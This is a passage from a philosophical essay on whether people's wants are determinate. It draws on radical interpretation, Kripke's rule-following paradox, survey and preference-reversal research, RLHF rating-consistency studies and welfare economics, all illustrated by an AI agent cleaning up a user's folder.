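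The philosopher Donald Davidson had already described a version of this problem. He imagined an interpreter who must understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what she believes. If she says something as it starts to rain, the interpreter can take it to mean "it's raining" only by assuming that she has noticed the rain and is sincere. The interpreter knows neither what she means nor what she believes, and needs each to work out the other, much as with the reward function and the planner. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence says the interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence that they mostly fit the world as the interpreter sees it.

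In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter much more information. He supposed we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, down to the charges on his particles, as well as his history and what depends on what in him. From this we must work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Two of Lewis's principles matter most here. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and they should be roughly the ones we would have had in his place.

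Lewis holds that these principles are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, and this is the best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. On his view, if everything a woman does and feels is what we would expect of someone who loves cake, then anyone who says she hates it is misusing the word "hate." The cake-hater is therefore not a rival explanation that the evidence has failed to exclude.

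The problem with the minus signs also looks less deep. "Maximises R" and "minimises −R" describe the same person, just as a bank balance of −£50 is a debt of £50. Harm comes only if an AI takes −R from the second description and maximises it. So on Lewis's view, the facts about Mara plus the meaning of "want" could settle what she wants. The question would still be factual, since counting the rivers in Wales also requires knowing what "river" means.

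It isn't clear that the meaning of "want" is precise enough for this. The procrastinating Mara and the complaining Mara are both sensible people with ordinary desires, so Lewis's two principles don't obviously favour either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that several philosophers concluded from cases of this kind that there can never be one correct way of determining what a person means and believes. Davidson thought this largely harmless and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison is reasonable when the competing interpretations lead to the same action, but it fails if the agent would delete the drafts under one interpretation and keep them under the other.

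Lewis later amended his view. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl isn't a unique being. What counts as a desire in Karl can depend on the role that states like it play in others of his kind. If that is right, what Mara wants depends partly on facts about other people. A defender of the reduction can probably accept this, since these are still facts, but an agent could know everything about Mara and still need to know something about other human beings to work out what she wants.

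### Building the assumptions into an AI

Developers can also write the assumptions down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do this for an evaluator who can't see everything the AI has done. She may approve of code because she hasn't noticed a security hole in it. An AI that takes her rating at face value learns that she is happy with insecure code. If it models what she believed when she gave the rating, it can learn instead that she approved of the secure code she thought she had.

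For example, suppose Mara rates an agent's clean-ups by adding two numbers. The first is the value she places on a tidy folder, and the second is the value she places on a backup multiplied by how likely she thinks it is that one exists. When the agent tells her there is a backup, she is certain of it and gives 10. When it says nothing, she thinks the chance is one half and gives 7. The backup must then be worth 6 to her and the tidiness 4. If the agent was wrong and there was no backup, the clean-up she rated 10 was really worth 4.

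If she had been certain of a backup every time, her ratings would show only that the two values add up to 10. Lang and Forré study when this ambiguity disappears. In the example, it does because her beliefs varied enough to separate the two values.

The method needs a good model of the evaluator's beliefs, or at least a model broad enough to include the true one. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might provide this, but the suggestion is speculative and they report no experiments. The method also assumes that the evaluator sincerely rates what she thinks happened, so a bad rating reflects a false belief or a real dislike, never a perverse planner. This normative assumption is sensible, but the ratings can't confirm it.

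Another approach is to change the evaluator's behaviour to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, start from the same difficulty, that learning a person's reward function from her choices requires a model of how she makes them. They studied whether people can be led to express their preferences in ways that fit a chosen model. This could make ratings easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the chosen model was the right one for inferring what the person wants.

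Perhaps nobody needs to write the assumptions down, because language models learn them from human writing. Novels, advice columns and apologies are full of judgments about what people really wanted and where they went wrong. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a forum post written before today's language models, gives a reason for doubt. It argues that a system trained purely to predict people, with enough computing power, would be pushed towards describing them in more detail than we do when we talk about wants. It might then predict everything Mara does without using anything like our idea of a want.

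A commenter replied that human brains also differ in how they encode the world, yet travellers manage to learn what foreigners care about. The commenter suggested having the system look for cases where plausible interpretations conflict and ask people about them. Since then, language models have become good at discussing regret, temptation and procrastination in ordinary terms, which supports the commenter on one point, that a model can learn how we talk about wants.

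This doesn't contradict the theorem. A model trained on human writing has learned how people interpret one another, and a developer who trusts its interpretation of Mara is adding the assumption that people's interpretations are generally correct. That is a very good assumption in everyday cases, but on the forty drafts, the model will have read plenty of people on both sides.

### What did she mean by "the folder"?

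Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out an argument that, if sound, means there is no fact about what Mara meant when she gave the instruction on Tuesday. What she meant had looked like the safest case for the reduction.

Kripke's example is addition. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57 and now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus," an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. All your past answers fit both operations. You may remember a rule, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can suggest an equally odd meaning for "counting." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the argument concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines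 what she means. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and did not endorse it.

Suppose that whenever Mara has said "the folder" before, she was talking about current files or drafts. This fits a rule on which "the folder" means everything inside it, but it fits equally well a rule that leaves out the archive. Even if she thought the words "all of it" as she typed, they could have meant all of the work she was then doing. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only what Mara does, but Kripke's sceptic can inspect everything in her mind on Tuesday and still finds nothing that settles whether she meant to include the archive. If the sceptic is right, the question about her intention fails the test of determinacy, and no amount of evidence would help.

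But if the sceptic's argument works, it applies to nearly everything, including software bugs. A calculator program that answers 5 to 68 + 57 has a bug only if its author meant addition, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the author meant. So the argument gives no reason to think that questions about wants are less factual than questions about bugs, and the reduction depends on that comparison.

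Most philosophers who reply to Kripke look for a fact that does fix the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* examines the two most discussed kinds of answer. The first, reductive dispositionalism, appeals to how a person was disposed to use a word. On this view, if Mara would have said "yes, that too" had someone asked her about the archive on Tuesday, she meant the archive too. Kripke's main objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who reliably forgets to carry the one when she is tired still means addition, so the dispositionalist needs another normative assumption, this time about meaning, to say which dispositions count and which are errors.

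Non-reductionists hold that meaning something is a basic kind of mental fact that can't be explained in terms of anything else. On this view, Mara simply meant the whole folder. This is compatible with the reduction, which requires only a fact about the person, whether or not that fact can be restated without words like "meant." The view is less helpful for an archive she never thought about, because it's hard to see why a basic fact about her mind should include something that wasn't in her thoughts.

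Kripke reads Wittgenstein as giving up the search for such a fact and appealing instead to the community, which treats someone as meaning addition if her answers generally agree with everyone else's. On this view, what Mara's colleagues normally mean by cleaning up a folder bears directly on what we can say she meant. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys more recent answers to the paradox and some newer puzzles. No answer has won general acceptance.

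The agent doesn't need to wait for one. The dispositional reply has problems as a theory of meaning, but it suggests a good practical test for Mara's instruction. If she would have said yes on Tuesday to any fair question about the archive, the claim that she meant to include it is about as secure as most claims about what people mean. If she would have said yes to "Shall I clear out the old archive as well?" and no to "Shall I delete the records from the first phase?", her dispositions support neither reading of her instruction. Reading her mind more closely would only show the agent that her answer depended on how the question was worded.

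## Do people have settled wants before they are asked?

The example of Mara saying yes to one wording of the question about the archive and no to another is invented, but psychologists and survey researchers have collected real cases like it since the 1960s. These cases bear on whether wants are determinate, because a question can uncover what Mara wants only if she wanted something before the agent asked.

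### Answers from people with no opinion

In the late 1950s, a survey team asked the same Americans the same political questions several times, usually about two years apart. Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

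People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If many of them had been changing their minds, the more recent answer should have been the better guide. Converse concluded that some people hold a firm opinion and repeat it every time, while others have no opinion and answer more or less at random. An answer from someone with no opinion is called a non-attitude.

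The 13 in 20 gives a rough idea of how many people this might be. If a share *s* of the public has a firm opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the share taking the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

This equals 13/20 when s is 0.3, so seven people in ten would have no opinion on the typical question. That is probably too many, because Converse's model fitted almost perfectly on only one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on that question. On the others, he allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

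People answer questions even when they have no settled view, partly because they don't like to look ignorant. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) describes an experiment in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4% chose it, compared with 4.7% who gave that answer when nobody mentioned it. In another study the paper reviews, between 14% and 47% of people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question. Similarly, an agent that shows Mara two buttons, "keep" and "delete," will nearly always get an answer, even if she had no preference before it asked.

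Several critics blamed the questions instead. They argued that most people have a steady attitude, but a crude question measures it with a lot of error. This explains the pattern in the three answers equally well, since a fixed attitude plus fresh error each time would also make the first answer predict the third as well as the second does.

Converse had better evidence, though, from people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that issue were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalty, which was far steadier than opinion on any of the policies. The questions were evidently good enough for people who already cared about the issue.

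Smith thinks both sides draw too sharp a distinction. A person might understand an issue for the first time during the interview and react to it sincerely. It would be odd to call that reaction a long-held opinion, but it isn't random either.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for another

A constructed preference is one that someone forms while answering a question rather than recalls. The best-known evidence for such preferences comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a bigger prize, and also to bid for each bet separately. People who chose the bet they were likelier to win often put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize, which is called a preference reversal.

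Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about his answers to this pair:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | about 385 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | about 386 |

The average value of A is (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36, or about 385 points, and B's is about the same, so neither bet is a noticeably better deal. The student chose B all three times, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B.

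These answers could cost him money. Someone could sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, which he prefers, and then buy B from him for 400. He would have neither bet and be 150 points poorer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to a difference between how people price bets and how they choose between them. When people name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the effect isn't limited to students in a laboratory.

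Unlike non-attitudes, the student's answers are very consistent as long as the experimenter sticks to one method. Asking him the same question again next week would probably get the same answer and reveal no problem. To find out whether Mara has a settled preference, an agent therefore has to ask her in different ways as well as at different times.

The student picked B every time, yet he valued A at least 100 points higher every time. The bets are worth almost the same, so he may have had no firm preference between them, but that would explain wavering, not such a consistent pattern.

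Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer. He asked of preferences, "in what sense do they exist?" if different methods of eliciting them rank the same options differently. The experiments suggest that the student hadn't settled what he wanted before he was asked, but whether there is still a fact about what he wants is a separate question.

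### Do people rating AI answers do any better?

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. For PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with AI models and scored their replies. For PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

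Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores. By this measure, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

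Both figures are hard to take at face value. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same AI response. Participants saw up to four different replies to their opening prompt and scored each one, so someone who gave 80 to a good reply and 50 to a poor one was following the researchers' instructions.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful. By the classification in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases were people who gave that prompt a clearly higher score. These people were distinguishing between two different prompts, and they agreed with the researchers about which was more harmful.

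The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a fairer test, and on these the change of wording usually made little difference. Of people's paired scores, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

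Even this may overstate how inconsistent raters are, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would do it "without exploiting them," while the second drops that phrase and asks for detailed steps. For another pair, the same researcher treated a stated safety purpose as a reason to expect a lower harm score. More than a fifth of raters gave the two app prompts scores over 30 points apart, and some of them may have been responding to a real difference between the prompts.

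#### The 44 repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at a stricter set of 44 cases from PRISM, where the same person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. They sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
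| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The Kanye case shows how a rater might construct a preference when asked. A neutral reply can look balanced or evasive, and her score depends on which she happens to notice. Even a careful rater who cares about the question could give different scores on different occasions.

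The 57% figure covers only 44 cases, all chosen because their scores differed by at least 15 points. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, these cases can't be used to estimate how often people are inconsistent, so 57% isn't the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings, so it's unsurprising that they classed all the inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes.

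The repeats may have another problem. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two new replies from the same model at each step, and these could easily be identical for a short prompt like "thank you". Some of the 44 may therefore be identical replies that a person saw together, and a rater who assumed they must differ might well invent a difference.

#### Inattention and the flipped labels

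A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. That variation is weak evidence against inattention in PRISM, because bored people are especially likely to stop reading when the content is a greeting. Inattention could explain a good share of the 44 cases.

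Careless scoring explains the reactor results less well. The average score was 79.6 for one version of the prompts and 64.7 for the other. Carelessness should affect both versions about equally, so the 15-point gap suggests that raters were responding to something in the wording. The app prompts had nearly equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, so carelessness remains a possible explanation there.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated what happens when developers remove inconsistent raters. In the simulation, panels of five raters decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. The study reports that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If so, filtering makes the panel stricter as well as removing noise.

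However, "inconsistent" here refers to how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, compared with random selections of that person's scores. By this measure, someone who finds some questions about privacy innocent and others appalling would look less consistent than someone who disapproves of the whole topic. The flipped labels may therefore reflect a disagreement between these two kinds of rater. They show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded raters lacked real preferences.

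### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested more directly how well people know their own choices. Fifty participants each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. For some of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On four trials per person, Wu secretly showed the other response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

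Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 trials (9%) in which the response they had chosen was swapped for another. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness, and first demonstrated it with people choosing between photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown a different response, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information."

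The 91% figure overstates how often people failed to notice the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the written reason, and people may notice a swap but keep quiet, for example because they want to finish a paid task. In 69 of the 200 trials, the written reason fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. In another 71, the reason was too vague to match to either response. Participants clearly adopted the content of the swapped response in 42 trials, or 21%. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

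Failing to notice a swap also doesn't show that the participant had no preference. Participants were reading unfamiliar text, and once they had chosen, they could no longer see the two responses together. Someone could prefer one of two paragraphs and forget a few seconds later which was which. Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

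So the experiment is weak evidence about whether people's wants are determinate, but much better evidence about whether those wants can be detected. Wu's server recorded which response each person had picked, so there was a definite fact about the choice, and most people didn't object to a false account of it. If an agent tells Mara "I've removed the archive, as you asked," her failure to object is poor evidence that she asked for it. She might even explain why it was a good idea. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices influenced what people chose later, so a false account can affect new wants as well as memories of old ones.

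### Wants that form during the work

In all these studies, people answered questions that somebody else had picked. People judging work for their own purposes have more reason to care about the answer, but they may still not know what they want until they see some results.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied nine practitioners using a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise their criteria. The paper calls this criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs the practitioners had seen.

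Anyone who has marked a pile of essays will recognize this. After the tenth essay with a long quotation in its opening paragraph, the marker decides that she dislikes long quotations, and may go back to lower an earlier grade. She already had a general idea of a good essay but hadn't yet applied it to a feature she didn't expect, so it would be unfair to call her first grades non-attitudes. Similarly, Mara might discover that she cares about file dates only when the agent's clean-up resets them all.

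When criteria drift, a person may grade the same output differently on Monday and Friday. This can look like inconsistency, but Friday's grade is usually better informed, so averaging the two would throw away some of what the person has learned. With Converse's coin-tossers, there would be no reason to trust Friday's answer over Monday's. A developer who sees only the two grades can't easily tell the two cases apart, although the grader's reasons for the change might help.

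Preferences can also change because beliefs change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, had people compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and all the driving was legal. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well did.

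The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, in order to remove careless ones. But the introductory video could have affected which answers people felt sure of, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.

If the effect is real, it isn't obviously a sign of unsettled wants. A passenger who wants to arrive quickly and alive should prefer more caution from a worse driver. Her goals for the journey can stay fixed while her preference between two videos changes with her beliefs about the car. The same is true of Lang and Forré's evaluator. An agent that concluded from such answers that she likes slow driving would be mistaken, and would misjudge her preferences as soon as the car improved.

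### Which wants hold still

People's answers are much more stable than the most alarming examples suggest. Park and colleagues' participants repeated most of their survey answers two weeks later. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers on controversial cases roughly 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Their answers were not random, even though most of them had probably never faced such a decision.

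For *PRISM-X*, the longest follow-up of people who rate AI, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later and showed each one a statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. Daily use of AI in the group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their statement still reflected what they wanted. Just under half chose to edit it, mostly in small ways.

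This is encouraging, but Wu's experiment is a reason for caution, because people tend to go along with a view presented to them as their own. A stronger test would have asked participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one. General statements are also easy to keep agreeing with. Someone can agree for decades that an AI should be honest and helpful without ever deciding whether a neutral answer about Kanye West is balanced or evasive.

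The same participants were less consistent about particular models. They talked with four at a time, then scored and ranked them. The highest-scoring model also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Since people gave both answers in the same sitting, changing their minds can't explain much of the mismatch. Some of it probably comes from near-ties, because the two most popular models differed by only about 1.5 points out of 100 on average.

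People's behaviour matched their stated preferences much less well. The model they wrote to first, or most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. Behaviour may be a poor measure of what they wanted, since people also write more to a model that has misunderstood them.

The studies suggest that a want is likely to be settled if the person already cared about the matter, as with Converse's respondents who raised an issue unprompted. It is also more likely to be settled if one option is clearly worse for the person. Wants are least settled when the options are unfamiliar and about equally good, or when the person must put an exact number on a vague liking. Importance alone doesn't guarantee stability, since people's answers can be unstable even about who should get a kidney.

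None of these experiments was designed to measure intentions, which were the most promising case for the reduction. Wu's comes closest, because people in it had made a definite choice but were unreliable when reporting it. The same could be true of Mara's intention on Tuesday if she had the archive in mind when she typed. If she didn't, asking her on Wednesday may lead her to form a preference about the archive and report it as what she meant all along.

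Her preferences about the files also vary in how settled they are. If she has spent a year arguing with a client over who proposed what, she probably already wants to keep the drafts that prove it, and the agent should get much the same answer however it asks. If it asks her to score two new folder layouts out of 100, she will give it scores, but they may well be different next week.

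## If the answer varies with the question, is there still a fact?

Mara's agent asks her to score three new layouts for the shared folder out of ten to find out which she would like. It always tells her how many clicks each layout takes to reach a file and how many folders each one shows on the screen, but it varies the order of these two facts.

| Layout | Score with clicks first | Score with folders first |
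|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

Mara ranks the layouts A, B, C when the clicks come first and B, A, C when the folders do. She gives the same two rankings however often the agent asks, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student kept choosing one bet and pricing the other higher. She clearly doesn't want C. It is less clear whether she prefers A to B, or whether there is any fact about that. Economists have a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge what would make those people better off, and have tried several ways around it.

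### Averaging out the noise

One approach treats Mara's answers as noisy readings of a single hidden preference. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value to her, chance pushes that value up or down a little on each occasion, and she picks whichever option then comes out higher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a closely related model, Boltzmann rationality, as the most common model of human choice in machine learning. With two options, it gives

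P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the hidden values, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks each option half the time, and as β grows her chance of picking the worse one approaches zero.

This works well for some unstable answers. If Mara wavered between two similar layouts whatever the wording, the agent could ask her several times and average the results. But her choice between A and B consistently follows the wording. Suppose the agent asks ten times with each wording, and she picks A every time the clicks come first and B every time the folders do. If the two layouts were tied and the noise in each answer were independent, the chance of this split would be about one in a million.

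The average also depends on the agent's habits. If it puts the clicks first 70% of the time, Mara will pick A 70% of the time, and with β set to 1 the model will put A ahead by 0.85. If it puts the folders first 70% of the time, B will be ahead by the same amount, even though nothing about Mara is different.

A better model would include the effect of the wording. Let *d* be how much more she really likes A than B, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be what the two wordings add to A's lead. Her scores then give

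d + w₁ = 2
d + w₂ = −2

There are two equations and three unknowns. If the wording effects cancel out, d is 0 and the layouts are tied. If putting the clicks first has no effect, d is 2 and she prefers A. If putting the folders first has no effect, d is −2 and she prefers B. Asking more questions would give more precise values for the 2 and the −2 but wouldn't help to choose between these accounts. Choosing requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

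To assume that the effects cancel, we also need a list of wordings to average over, and there is no natural list. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, make this objection to any rule that follows what a person usually chooses. Anyone can invent more variations of a question, so counting variations doesn't show what the person wants. Weighting each variation by how often it comes up in real life isn't much better, because an unusual presentation may be the one that helps people see the options clearly.

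### Keeping what holds in every wording

The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious rule. Roughly, option x counts as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They don't try to infer the aims behind her choices, and they suggest that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices.

On this rule, A and B are both better than C, because Mara never picks C when A or B is available. The rule doesn't rank A against B, because she picks A over B in one wording and B over A in another. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a person is consistent within each wording, as Mara is, the rule amounts to a unanimous vote with one voter for each wording. One layout beats another only if she prefers it in every wording.

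However erratic a person's choices are, the rule never produces a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Someone who trades on her behalf only when the new option is at least as good under the rule can't lose her money the way Lichtenstein and Slovic's student could have lost 150 points. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can settle more comparisons without overruling some choice the person made. So to pick a winner between A and B, the agent has to set aside one of Mara's answers.

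But extra wordings can remove rankings and never add them, so a single bad question can make the rule much less useful. If the agent once marks C as "recommended" and Mara picks it in a hurry, C is no longer worse than A or B, and the rule ranks nothing. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but the analyst must say which situations those are.

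Someone must also decide that layout A is the same option in both wordings. If every detail of the question were part of the option, Mara would never face the same option twice, so she could never contradict herself and her choices would be no guide to any new case. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a detail would still matter if somebody else made the choice for her. The colour of a car would, since she has to drive it, but the order in which she reads two facts about a folder wouldn't. This test is sensible, but it is another premise that doesn't come from her answers.

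### Trusting one wording more than another

The agent could get a full ranking by deciding that one of the wordings gives the better answer, and sometimes there is a good reason to. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who chooses one option when he hears a description of both, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should trust the choice he made when he heard the whole description.

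Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, later proposed that a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies in a cafeteria because he doesn't know they are meat-free. His choice of a worse pudding doesn't show what he wants.

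If Mara skimmed the question when the folders came first and missed the number of clicks, the agent can drop that answer and conclude that she prefers A. If she stopped reading after the first fact both times, it should drop both answers and ask again. But if she read and understood everything, the test gives no reason to drop either answer.

Many well-known effects of context are of this last kind. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 when they were choosing between the mug and money, and $7.12 when they already had the mug and were deciding whether to sell it. Nobody was confused about the mug, and although the difference looks irrational, that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

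The choices people make when they are calm may not be a better guide to what they want. Infante and colleagues also describe a study of workers who picked a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The choice after lunch may have been wiser because hunger wasn't distorting it, or people who have just eaten may forget what hunger is like. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same disagreement about choices made in advance and choices made on the spot, and conclude that we can't resolve it from the choices alone.

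Asking Mara which wording she trusts would not be enough, because her answer would be another response to a question with its own wording. She might then need to say whether she trusts that answer, and so on without end. Her considered view of her own answers may well deserve extra weight, but another answer from her can't establish that it has this authority.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues think much of this work rests on a mistaken picture of people. Economists who try to correct a person's choices often say they are recovering the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned properly. This assumes that proper reasoning would produce a consistent set of preferences. In effect, these economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological evidence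 for such an agent.

They test the idea with a character called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of everything ever published, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe tends to choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if his values don't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment, he may have no overall preference. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So even if all of Joe's errors were removed, the placement of the food could still affect his choice.

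If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there is little sense in which Joe had that ranking all along. The same goes for Mara, because even with unlimited patience she might prefer A when the clicks come first.

Sugden's objection applies to only part of Bernheim and Rangel's approach. In a later response to critics, he accepts that keeping only the unanimous comparisons doesn't assume an inner rational agent, and withdraws an earlier description of that step as "rather unhelpful." He still objects to throwing out some choices as mistakes, but not in every case. If a woman picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, he is content to call that a mistake.

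Sugden is less satisfied with how researchers interpreted an experiment on investments. Some people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw the final payout or the rate of return. The researchers trusted the answers about the payout, because many people don't understand compound interest. Sugden replies that the rate and the payout are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. The researchers seem to have the better case when someone forms a false belief. At 5% a year for 30 years, money grows to about 4.3 times the original amount, but a person who ignores compounding would expect 2.5 times. But Sugden is right that many people may never work out a figure, and then it isn't obvious which belief to correct.

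Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel in a different way. People may have no ready-made ranking of snacks, but they have desires about taste, health and cost. A choice can be a mistake because it serves those desires badly, even if there is no hidden ranking or inner agent. These desires may also be too imprecise to rank every pair of snacks, which is a good reason to leave some pairs unranked. A welfare economist who ranks them anyway may be "imposing precision where there is none." Sugden answers that the desires could be as sensitive to context as the choices are. Mara, for example, may really care more about speed while she is thinking about clicks.

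The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had also criticised, denied that correcting preferences requires an inner agent. If someone cares about her health and regrets every sugar binge, her other attitudes already show which choice was the mistake. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) maintain that his response implicitly uses the inner-agent model. Either way, Hausman's approach works only when a person's other attitudes favour one side. Mara doesn't regret either answer. Changing either one would make her consistent, and neither change is smaller than the other.

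The criticism is therefore strongest against attempts to choose between two answers that a person gave with full understanding. It has little force against correcting plain misunderstandings, or against the modest conclusion that Mara prefers A and B to C.

### What the agent should tell her

An agent that can't say whether Mara prefers A or B may be in any of several positions, and they call for different reports.

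The agent may simply not know what Mara wants. If she settled on A last month and told a colleague, there is a fact that the agent hasn't found. It can reasonably report a probability, such as "I think you prefer A, but I'm only 70% sure," and look for more evidence. In the other cases a probability is misleading, because "50% A" suggests a hidden answer that further questions might uncover.

In a case of vagueness, by contrast, Mara may lean towards A so slightly that even someone who knows exactly how strong the lean is would be unsure whether to call it a preference. The agent should report the slight lean, along with anything that is true wherever one draws the line for what counts as a preference, such as that C comes last.

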